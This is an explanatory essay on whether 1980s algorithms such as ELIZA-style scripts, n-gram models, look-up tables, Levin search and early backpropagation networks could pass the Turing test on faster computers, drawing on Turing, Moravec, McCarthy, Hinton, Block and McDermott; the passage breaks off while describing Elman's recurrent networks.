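# Could 1980s algorithms hold a human-like conversation on faster computers, and will computers keep getting faster?

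## What does the claim say, and who has argued for or against it?

The claim is that algorithms from the 1980s would hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's if they ran on fast enough computers. It is part of an old argument in artificial intelligence about whether slow machines or missing ideas held the field back for so long. It also depends on computers continuing to get faster, which is less obvious than it once was because the clock speed of single processors has levelled off, even though the parts of chips are still shrinking. The claim has no identified author, though several well-known researchers came close to making it.

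The claim concerns algorithms published by the end of 1989. They include scripts of hand-written rules, programs that count which words follow which, and neural networks that learn by backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how much each adjustable number (or weight) in a network contributed to its error, so that the program can correct all the weights. Some of these networks were simple recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time and keep a summary of what came before.

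People who argue about the claim often have different claims in mind. Three need keeping apart:

1. The unlimited-speed reading: on a computer of any speed whatever, at least one algorithm from before 1990 would pass for human.
2. The learning-rule reading: backpropagation is a good enough way to learn, provided that it trains network designs from later decades, such as the transformer of 2017, the design behind current chatbots.
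3. The whole-package reading: a 1980s network, with the design and the training recipe of its time, would pass if it ran faster and nothing else changed.

These readings call for different evidence. The unlimited-speed reading can be judged only by argument, because nobody has such a computer, and it includes programs that no one could ever build. The whole-package reading can almost be tested by experiment, by running the old network on a new machine. Anyone who defends the learning-rule reading accepts that network design had to improve. One can therefore accept that reading and reject the whole-package one, as some of the researchers below roughly do.

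### The Turing test

To "pass for human" means to pass a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit out of sight and type their answers. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the version most people now know, in which a judge questions one person and one machine and must say which is the machine.

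The judge knows that one of the two is a machine, so the program is harder to pass off as human than it would be if the judge suspected nothing. The test is easier in another respect, because the judge is a layman. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that the judge "should not be expert about machines".

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 bits, so by his estimate a machine that played this well would need about six thousand times more storage.

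The 70 per cent threshold is fairly lenient, because a machine could meet it while judges still did clearly better than the 50 per cent they would get by tossing a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the forecast from the test because an experimenter can change the length of the conversation and the pass mark. It also recommends many trials, and gives little weight to the small contests in which simple chatbots fooled a third or a half of the judges. Whether a 1980s algorithm "would pass" may depend heavily on whether it faces a layman for five minutes or an expert for an hour.

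Bawagan (2021) reported in *Physics World* on proposals to limit the memory and power of any program taking the test, so that it cannot win by brute force. Under such rules, the version of the claim that assumes unlimited speed would fail by definition.

### Algorithm, data and machine

An algorithm is a procedure, the data are what it works on or learns from, and the machine carries out the steps. It is easy to credit one of these three with what another contributes. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes backpropagation as making small changes to a network, repeated over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples. The algorithm is the same across that range, while the number of examples and the machine needed to process them differ.

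The separation between algorithm and machine also goes back to Turing. He pointed out that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any other, so that "considerations of speed apart" nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task. A 1980s program will therefore run on a modern computer. The difficulty for the claim is that a script of fixed rules will give the same answers, only sooner. Speed improves the answers when a program can search more possibilities in the time allowed, or when it learns and the extra speed makes it practical to train a larger network on more examples. A network that learns to converse needs more text as well as more speed, and a faster computer does not supply the text. Under a strict whole-package reading, the old network would have only the text its builders could get in 1989.

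"Faster" can refer to clock speed, serial speed or throughput. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, so a three-gigahertz processor completes three billion. Serial speed is how quickly a machine completes steps that it must do in order because each depends on the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work a machine does per second, including work it does in parallel. The arithmetic in neural networks is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication or addition. A computer that sustains ten trillion FLOP per second finishes a job of 10^18 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

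Connecting more processors raises a computer's throughput but not its serial speed. Roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers and got more than ten trillion operations per second, or only about 4.5 billion per processor. A job that splits into thousands of independent pieces runs much faster on such a machine, but a job in which every step waits for the one before runs no faster than on a single Mac. A recurrent network partly has this problem with language, because it must process the ninth word of a sentence before the tenth, however many processors are available.

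### Moravec, McCarthy and the missing factor of a million

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and he found the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far the PDP-10 fell short of the human nervous system. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not, and that each can change about once a millisecond. That makes 40 trillion changes per second, which he put at about a million times the PDP-10's maximum rate. He also estimated, from the number of simple image operations the visual system seems to perform, that sight alone would take 100,000 PDP-10s.

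Moravec thought that this gap distorted the whole field. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that nobody had the machines to run them, so researchers exhausted themselves looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, comparing the situation to aviation before engines were light enough.

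Moravec's argument sounds much like the claim, but he did not expect the programs of 1976 to stay as they were. He thought faster machines would come first and lead to better algorithms, by letting researchers try rival schemes, see which worked and improve on them.

Moravec's dates slipped. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing power within ten years. He later recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990. Meanwhile, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion and then to a hundred trillion. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, derived the last figure from the retina. He judged that its detection of edges and motion is worth 1,000 million instructions per second, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is that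 much larger. An estimate that changes a hundredfold in twenty-five years is uncertain, though perhaps not too uncertain for an argument about factors of a million.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also argued from history that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and that cheap machines powerful enough to match the human brain should arrive in the 2020s. This correlation cannot settle whether 1980s algorithms could hold a human-like conversation on faster computers, because the programs changed over the same years as the machines.

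The first rebuttal came within weeks of the 1976 essay, from John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford. In a note filed under his initials, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy began by doubting that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available. He called the essay's remark about brute-force solutions "simply false", but allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

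In the note, McCarthy used Moravec's own figures to calculate that the PDP-10 should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, which is under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he ought to be able to demonstrate it, even if only slowly.

The same challenge applies to conversation. If a 1980s program had lacked only speed, its developers could have shown this by letting it take a week over each reply. Neither this exchange nor the series of later essays that continues it contains such a demonstration. The challenge is much weaker against programs that learn, because a training run that takes a month on a machine a million times faster than a 1980s computer would have taken more than 80,000 years on the older machine, too long for anyone to demonstrate.

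Moravec returned to the dispute in a later essay, *ripples and puddles*. He wrote that the view that existing hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This argument is strong for robots but much weaker for typed conversation, where a person produces a few characters a second and the judge sees nothing else. Moravec's most careful numbers are about vision. Applying them to conversation requires the further assumption that talking like a person takes roughly as much computing as a whole brain does.

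In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) was still of the opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas. His position is close to the reverse of the claim, because he thought the old machines were adequate but the old algorithms were not. It is very hard to test because it concerns the best possible program, which nobody has written. A huge machine that talks well would not refute it, because McCarthy held that when computers need a lot of computation to match people, their designers have not understood the task well enough to do it efficiently.

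Turing had taken a similar line in 1950. He wrote that the problem "is mainly one of programming" and that it was probably unnecessary to make the machines any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Moravec's figures for the components give the same factor of a thousand, since his neuron changes once a millisecond and his PDP-10 executes an instruction every microsecond. But Turing compared the serial speed of one part with that of one cell, while Moravec compared the throughput of the whole machine with that of 40 billion cells working at once. This turned the machine's thousandfold advantage into a millionfold deficit.

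Turing also meant more by "programming" than writing code by hand. He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and he thought a quicker method seemed desirable. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. This splits the work into an algorithm and its data, much as a learning network does. In a 1951 letter that Gonçalves quotes, Turing called the gap between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter", but worried that people might have enough capacity and still fail to find the program. He belongs, though not very firmly, with those who emphasize ideas over hardware.

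### What Hinton and Sutton blamed

Neural networks trained by backpropagation were the 1980s' best attempt at a machine that could be taught, but by the 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on them. In his 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation, listed four things that were wrong with it in 1986. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers also "initialized the weights in a stupid way", meaning that they started training from badly chosen numbers. Finally, they used the wrong non-linearity, the function that each unit of a network applies to its input before passing the result on. The older networks used an S-shaped curve. Its simpler replacement, max(0, x), returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

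People quote this list in support of the claim, and it does support the learning-rule reading, because the learning rule is not among the faults. But it counts against the claim when applied to the whole package, because only one of the four items is about speed. One is about data, and the other two are mistakes in the recipe that a faster computer would not have fixed. Correcting them takes little code, so a defender of the claim could call them details, but how much they matter is an empirical question.

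The multipliers are rough. Hinton gave an earlier version of the list in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, where he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. His figure for computers rose from thousands to millions in about three years, which suggests an expert's sense of scale rather than a calculation. A founder of Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, told Web of Stories that its machine had turned out to be "thousands of times too slow" for neural networks.

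Hinton's evidence comes mostly from recognising images and speech. His main example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A type of network that he dates to 1987 got 16.4 per cent wrong, while the best rival entry he lists got 26.1 per cent wrong. It used 1.2 million training images, the new non-linearity, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. Yann LeCun, who developed that type of network, described a similar mixture to Communications of the ACM: faster computers, more data and some "simple architectural tricks". The winning network was an old design with newer parts, and sorting photographs is very different from holding a conversation.

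Rich Sutton, best known for his work on machines that learn from reward, made the most general case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years, the methods that won were general ones that could use ever more computation, above all search and learning, and that attempts to build in human knowledge helped for a while and then got in the way. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs that encoded facts about words and the vocal tract.

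Sutton's argument supports the claim less than it appears to. In his own examples, the methods changed as computers grew more powerful: Go also needed programs that learned by playing against themselves, and speech recognition moved from statistical models to deep networks. He was advising researchers on which kinds of new method to look for, not suggesting that they stop looking. His examples are also all successes, so they cannot show how often general methods failed despite getting more computing power. He attributes the progress to the falling cost of each unit of computation, which can continue to fall even when clock speeds do not rise.

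## Could scripts, word counts or look-up tables pass for human if run fast enough?

Without neural networks, programmers in the 1980s could still build a conversational program from scripted rules or word counts. Two other methods are possible in theory: a table with a reply for every possible conversation, and a search through every possible program. A script gains almost nothing from a faster computer, while a search through all programs could use all the speed any computer offers.

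### Scripts

The best-known script program is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, and it became famous as a chatbot more or less by accident.

ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) scans a typed sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each of those has templates for assembling a reply. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits this into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply template is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate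 you". It would treat "It seems that you envy me" the same way, because nothing in the program represents hatred or envy.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or reuses something the person typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, which she had mentioned near the start. The program can make the question seem perceptive just by putting a stock phrase in front of a stored sentence.

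Weizenbaum cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist because a therapist can hold a conversation while knowing almost nothing about the subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Much of the intelligence in the conversation therefore comes from the person typing.

ELIZA was already fast enough for conversation in 1966. Weizenbaum reported that the delays were tolerable on a mainframe that many people were using at once. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout of the program in his archives and getting it running again on software that imitates the same mainframe. Anyone can now run this version on an ordinary computer, but its replies are no better than they were in 1966.

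Scripts were good enough to fool some people. Before the first Loebner Prize contest, a restricted Turing test held in Boston in 1991, the organisers had prospective judges chat for a few minutes with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, then asked whether they had been talking to a person or a computer (Seibel, 1992, *Turing Test, Etc*). More than half said a person. This was probably due more to their never having used a chatbot than to the program's ability, since judges in recent controlled tests have picked ELIZA as the human less than a quarter of the time. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) noted in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do.

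A much ruder version of ELIZA did better in 1989. Mark Humphrys, then a student at University College Dublin, had written it to reply with insults, expressions of boredom and intrusive questions about the user's sex life. Humphrys (2008) recounts in *How my program passed the Turing Test* that he connected it to BITNET, an international university network, so that it answered his messages while he was away. On 2 May 1989 a stranger at Drake University in Iowa sent him a message and argued with the program for an hour and a half.

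The program had no memory. For every message, the system made a fresh copy of the program, gave it the first fifty characters and sent back one line. Some of its best replies were accidents. It brought up sex because "there" matched a list of sexual words. When the stranger later demanded that it type something new, it replied that Paris is a beautiful city, because "new" matched a list of holiday words.

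The stranger noticed the repetition and complained that his correspondent sounded like a robot, but he concluded that he was talking to a slow typist who had assigned stock phrases to keys. The program's slowness may have helped it. In the 1991 contest, by contrast, one program faked a typing error to seem human but, Seibel reports, typed the correction ten times faster than any person could.

Humphrys argues that his program passed the Turing test, depending on how one defines the rules, and he credits much of its success to surprise. Friends who knew they were talking to a program had short, dull conversations with it. The stranger in Iowa, unlike Turing's judge, had no warning that the other party might be a program. Humphrys's classmates wrote versions with memory and better sentence analysis, but he thought their replies were bland. His own program had better-written scripts, which a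 faster computer would not provide.

### Word counts

A program that counts words can at least improve without anyone writing more rules. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using this formula:

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count(previous n − 1 words followed by word) / count(previous n − 1 words)

If a body of text contains "the cat" 200 times and "the cat sat" 30 times, a three-word model gives "sat" a probability of 30/200, or 15 per cent, after "the cat". To generate text, the program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, moves along one word and repeats.

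In the 1980s, researchers at Bell Labs used this method to write posts for Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, under the name Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain". A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The program chose each word based on the previous two. Its posts usually made sense for only a few words at a time, though some readers seem to have thought an eccentric person wrote them.

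Looking further back should help, but the number of possible sequences grows much faster than any collection of text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word sequences and 10^20 five-word sequences. The Brown Corpus, a standard research collection from the 1960s, has about a million words, so it can contain at most about one in a million of the three-word sequences. The formula above assigns a probability of zero to every sequence missing from the text, including many that are good English.

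Slava Katz of IBM published a remedy in 1987, which he called back-off. It slightly lowers the probabilities of rare sequences that occur in the text and divides the difference among sequences that do not. If the text never contains "the tired cat sat", for example, the model uses how often "sat" follows "tired cat", or if necessary how often it follows "cat". It scales these figures so that all the probabilities still add up to one. This removes the zero probabilities, but it ignores the earlier words, which may be the ones that matter.

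In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google applied the method to far more text, up to two trillion words, or about two million times the size of the Brown Corpus. They used sequences of up to five words and a crude version of back-off called Stupid Backoff. With that much text, it worked nearly as well as more careful methods and improved Google's machine translation. But it only helped choose the most fluent of several possible translations, whose meaning came from the original sentence, whereas a program holding a conversation has to come up with something to say.

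Even the two trillion words in Google's collection can contain at most one in fifty million of the possible five-word sequences. Most of those sequences are nonsense, so a fairer comparison counts only plausible English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character about doubles the number of plausible texts. A ten-word passage has around 55 characters, so there are about 2^55 (36 million billion) plausible ones, or about 18,000 times the number of words in the collection.

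Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, removed the fixed limit on sequence length. It searches up to five trillion tokens (words or word fragments) for the longest match to the end of the current text, and counts which tokens came next. In tests on existing documents, it predicted the next token correctly 47 per cent of the time, and adding its counts to neural networks' predictions made those predictions more accurate. But when Liu and colleagues used the counts to help generate open-ended text, they sometimes favoured completely irrelevant words, and the text digressed.

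Conversation is hard for such a model. Suppose a judge says at the start that her name is Pradeep, and twenty messages later asks the program what her name is. The full conversation has never occurred before, so the longest match in the program's text will usually be just the last few words, and the program will favour whatever names most often follow them. More text makes the matches somewhat longer, but no collection will contain that whole conversation.

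Faster computers help word counting only indirectly, because counting takes one pass through the text and a faster machine just produces the same counts sooner. Better predictions require more text and more storage, and each extra word of context multiplies the amount required.

### A table of every conversation

The obvious way to avoid the gaps is to cover every possible conversation. Block described such a program, although McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. If a test lasts an hour and people type at limited speed, the number of possible conversations is finite, so programmers could in theory write down all those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the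 next line. Each time the judge types again, the machine picks a conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line of that one.

Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster" and used it to argue that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system as well as how it behaves. Philosophers still disagree about that. The claim about 1980s algorithms depends only on his premise that the table would pass.

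The look-up table would be far too large to store. Suppose the judge types 300 characters in the whole conversation, or about 55 words, using only the 26 letters and the space. There are 27^300 possible inputs, or about 10^429. Nearly all are gibberish, and one stock reply might do for those. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character of English, that would still leave 2^300 plausible inputs, or about 10^90. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion entries.

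The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites a much higher physical limit of roughly 10^122 bits in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A look-up table would exceed that limit too if the judge typed a little over 400 characters.

McDermott's estimate is for a longer test, in which the judge can type up to 500 characters per message. The characters on an ordinary keyboard allow about 10^988 possible messages, and requiring the judge to use mostly common words reduces this to about 10^367. For comparison, he put the volume of the observable universe at about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being a unit far smaller than any particle. For fifty exchanges he gave about 10^17,500 entries, although his figure of 10^367 for one message implies about 10^18,350. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 10^22,278 from a later version of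 his paper. With any of these numbers, the table is logically possible, but nobody could build it in this universe.

A look-up table also needs very little speed. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. If the entries form a branching tree, the machine follows one branch for each character the judge types, which an old processor could do easily. The table needs storage instead, and at one bit per character, a million times more storage extends the conversation by only twenty characters.

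Answering too quickly could even let the judge identify the machine. McDermott imagines a look-up table that imitates someone's Aunt Bertha. She would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each reply in the table has to specify when to print each character.

Some programming tricks would make the table smaller. The judge who introduces herself as Pradeep might have said Fred or Michio instead, and a complete table needs a separate branch for each name. A programmer could merge the branches by storing the name and inserting it where needed, as ELIZA does with pieces of a sentence. Block speculated that a table with enough such tricks might be physically possible. McDermott replied that nobody has a short list of tricks that comes close to shrinking the table enough. To do that, a programmer would have to work out how grammar, meaning and changes of topic fit together,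 which is research in artificial intelligence.

Someone also has to fill in the table. McDermott starts with an actor who sits behind the screen and types the replies, which is plainly cheating. He then supposes that many actors record replies to every possible first message just before the judge types one. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. McDermott adds rounds of conversation until the actors have recorded the whole table in advance, and finds no point at which the judge stops talking to them. Actors who recorded their replies long before the test would also know nothing about recent events.

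He does offer a way to make the table without actors. If someone had a program that accurately modelled a person's mind, a mechanical procedure could expand it into a list of every input and the reply to it. But anyone with such a program could enter it in the Turing test directly. The table is therefore not an independent way to get a program that talks like a person, because someone has to supply that ability before the table can be made.

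### Searching for the program

An enormously fast computer might itself find a program that can pass for human. In 1973, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a method for searching through all possible programs. The method was therefore available in the 1980s, and it can use any amount of speed.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains Levin's search, a method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to give a certain large number may be hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Every program is a string of bits, so a computer can list all of them. The search runs them side by side, giving a program of length l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computer's time. It checks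 each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

If a program l bits long would find and check the answer in time t, the search takes at most about 2^l × t, even if nobody knows beforehand which program it is. A twenty-bit program gets roughly a millionth of the computer's time, so the search may take a million times longer than running that program alone.

The factor 2^l makes the method impractical. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster can find programs only twenty bits longer in the same time, or two and a half characters of code at eight bits per character. Block describes a 200-line version of ELIZA. At thirty characters per line, the program would be 48,000 bits long and the factor would be around 10^14,449. This is a worst-case bound, and a shorter program might do the same job, but any program that talks much better than ELIZA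 is unlikely to be tiny.

A more ambitious relative of this method is AIXI-tl, which Hutter introduced in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), too late to count as a 1980s algorithm. It is a limited version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent whose choices no computer, however fast, can calculate exactly. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in each cycle of input and output AIXI-tl runs every program up to length l for a time t and picks the best output, which takes time of order t × 2^l. For programs of up to a thousand bits, the factor 2^l is about 10^301.

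On a computer of unlimited speed these factors would not matter. The difficulty would then be judging the results. Levin's search needs a quick way to recognise a correct answer, and AIXI-tl needs some measure of which output is best. For a Turing test, the obvious check is a human judge, and a faster computer does not make people judge faster. If all eight billion people on Earth tested a different program every five minutes, without sleeping, they could test about 840 trillion programs in a year. That is enough to cover every program up to 48 bits long, the length of a six-letter word.

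Hutter's 2002 paper describes another search that replaces Levin's multiplying factor with a factor of five, plus an enormous fixed amount of computing time. But the search accepts a program only when it finds a proof that the program meets a formal specification. Hutter says the method does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and nobody has written a formal specification of how to talk like a person.

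Recorded text offers a way round this and is probably the best argument for the unlimited-speed reading. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a general method of prediction: take every program that could have produced the data so far and combine their predictions of what comes next, giving more weight to shorter programs. The exact method is uncomputable, but a version that limits program length and running time can be computed. The computer can check each program itself by comparing its output with the recorded text. Given a large enough library of human conversations and unlimited speed, such a search might well find a program that continues a new conversation much as a person would.

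The search would then depend on the library. Speed lets the computer extract everything useful from the recordings, including patterns that no n-gram model could find, but it can't supply information about people that the recordings leave out. A computer that had only the digits of pi could search forever without working out what people usually say about the weather. Nobody knows how much text a perfect search would need. It might need much less than current chatbots use, perhaps no more than a 1989 library could supply, but that is a guess.

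### What unlimited speed would settle

Aaronson uses the look-up table to argue that the existence of problems no computer can solve does not by itself show that a computer cannot pass the Turing test. He assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious, which is far more than anyone exchanges in practice. A table covering every exchange up to that length would be finite, so a computer could in principle produce the right replies. A critic therefore has to argue either that passing the test would not prove anything or that it would take an astronomical amount of computing.

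The second option leads Aaronson to consider, without endorsing, the possibility that every program that passes must be about as inefficient as the table, using computing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it. Mathematicians have not even proved that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A chatbot that passed a reasonably long test on real hardware would be strong evidence against the speculation.

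A footnote in his paper gives a variation, which he credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which an efficient program that talks like a person might exist but take exponential resources to find. I think this is closer to the real difficulty with 1980s algorithms, because finding a program can take far more computation than running it. Some string of bits could have been a program that talked like a person and ran comfortably on a 1989 computer, even though nobody had a practical way to find it.

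The unlimited-speed reading is therefore true if "speed" includes unlimited memory and a suitable table only has to exist. It is probably also true in the more interesting sense that a search method known by 1989 could find a program that passes, if someone supplied the recorded conversations. Neither sense shows that 1980s programmers lacked only faster machines. The scripts and word counts they could run gain little or nothing from speed, and the methods that can use unlimited speed need more than any physical computer could provide.

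## How did the neural networks of the 1980s learn, and what stopped them?

Searching through all possible programs is hopeless partly because the failure of one program doesn't help you choose the next. Neural networks trained by backpropagation avoid this problem, because backpropagation uses each error to calculate which way to adjust every weight. That made learning practical on 1980s computers. But backpropagation works badly on long sequences, such as conversations, and researchers didn't work out why until the 1990s.

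### Backpropagation

A neural network consists of units, each of which produces a number, and weighted connections between them. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function. In the 1980s this was usually the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that Hinton later listed among the mistakes of 1986:

f(total) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

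Each unit turns a large negative total into nearly 0 and a large positive one into nearly 1. The units form layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers between them hold whatever intermediate results turn out to be useful.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the answer is, which researchers call the loss or error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the squared difference between the actual output y and the desired output d:

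E = ½ (y − d)²

With several outputs and many examples, the program adds up the errors. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how fast E changes with each weight. Under this rule, if one quantity affects a second, which affects a third, the overall rate of change is the product of the two separate rates.

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. The weight w1 connects the input to the hidden unit, and w2 connects the hidden unit to the output. For w2, the chain rule gives

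dE/dw2 = (y − d) × y(1 − y) × h

Here y − d is the slope of the error, y(1 − y) is the slope of the logistic function, and h appears because the output unit's total is w2 × h. A change to w1 has to pass through the hidden unit as well:

dE/dw1 = (y − d) × y(1 − y) × w2 × h(1 − h) × x

Both formulas begin with the same two factors. The program calculates these once at the output and reuses them for the layer below, and it continues backwards through a deeper network in the same way. Because of this reuse, backpropagation can calculate the effect of every weight with only as much computation as a few runs of the network. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the result would take a separate run for every weight.

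Suppose x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 1 and the desired output is 1. The hidden unit produces f(0.5) = 0.622, the output is f(0.622) = 0.651, and the error is 0.061. The two shared factors multiply to −0.079. The derivative for w2 is −0.079 × 0.622 = −0.049, and the derivative for w1 is −0.079 × 1 × 0.622 × 0.378 × 1 = −0.019. Both are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the error. The program multiplies each derivative by a step size called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 1, w2 becomes 1.049 and w1 becomes 0.519. The output rises to 0.659 and the error falls to 0.058. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

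The 1986 letter made the method famous, but Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos had independently derived the same calculation in the 1970s, according to Papernotes' *Backprop*. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in a computer program, and Werbos saw a use for the method in neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues cite neither, though they credit David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants.

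Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with hidden units on 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with identical structures. It got the other four right. Its inputs had a separate unit for each of the 24 people and contained nothing about age or nationality, yet some hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. A table of word counts has no such link between an English aunt and her Italian counterpart. Four questions make a very small test, but the result suggested that networks could generalise in a way that word counts could not.

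Training could get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that is not very good but that every small change makes worse. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely saw this happen, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections fixed it. A faster computer would help because it can handle more connections.

### NETtalk

The best-known language program of this kind was NETtalk, which turned written English into speech sounds (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*). The network took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. A commercial speech synthesiser turned its output into audible speech.

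Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained NETtalk on 1,024 words from recordings of a child in first grade. Early on it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes through the text it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. It got 78 per cent right on the child's next 439 words, which it had not trained on, so it had done more than memorise its examples.

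More computing power would have helped NETtalk. On a VAX, a common minicomputer of the time, a network of 10,000 weights could train on only about two letters per second. Sejnowski and Rosenberg kept the window to seven letters partly because they lacked the computing power for a larger network. On the thousand most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent accuracy, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. Widening the window to eleven letters raised the accuracy of an 80-unit network from 95 to 97.5 per cent.

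Pronunciation depends mostly on nearby letters, but a reply in conversation may depend on something the judge typed ten minutes earlier. A window wide enough to cover that would need an enormous number of weights. Elman (1990) pointed out another problem with such windows in *Finding Structure in Time*. If the same pattern appears two places further along, it activates different input units, which have different weights, so what the network learned about it in the first position does not carry over to the second.

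### Jordan's and Elman's networks

The alternative was to give the network some memory. In 1986 Michael Jordan described a network that fed its own previous output back in alongside the next input. Jeffrey Elman, a linguist in San Diego, changed this in a 1988 report, which he published as a paper in 1990. His network copies the state of its hidden units instead of its output. At each step the hidden units receive the current word and a copy of their own previous state:

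new state = f(weights × current word + weights × previous state)

In a recurrent network, each state depends on the one before it, back to the beginning, so traces of every earlier word can in principle survive. The network uses the same weights at every position, so it can recognize a pattern even when the pattern shifts to a different position.

Rumelhart and colleagues had already explained how to train a recurrent network. A recurrent network that runs for three steps does the same calculation as an ordinary three-layer network in which every layer has the same weights. The program "unrolls" the recurrent network into these layers, so a hundred-word passage becomes a network with a hundred layers. The program stores every unit's output at every step, runs backpropagation from the last step to the first, and then averages the changes for each shared weight.

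Elman reduced the computation by treating the copied state as ordinary input, so the error went back only one step.

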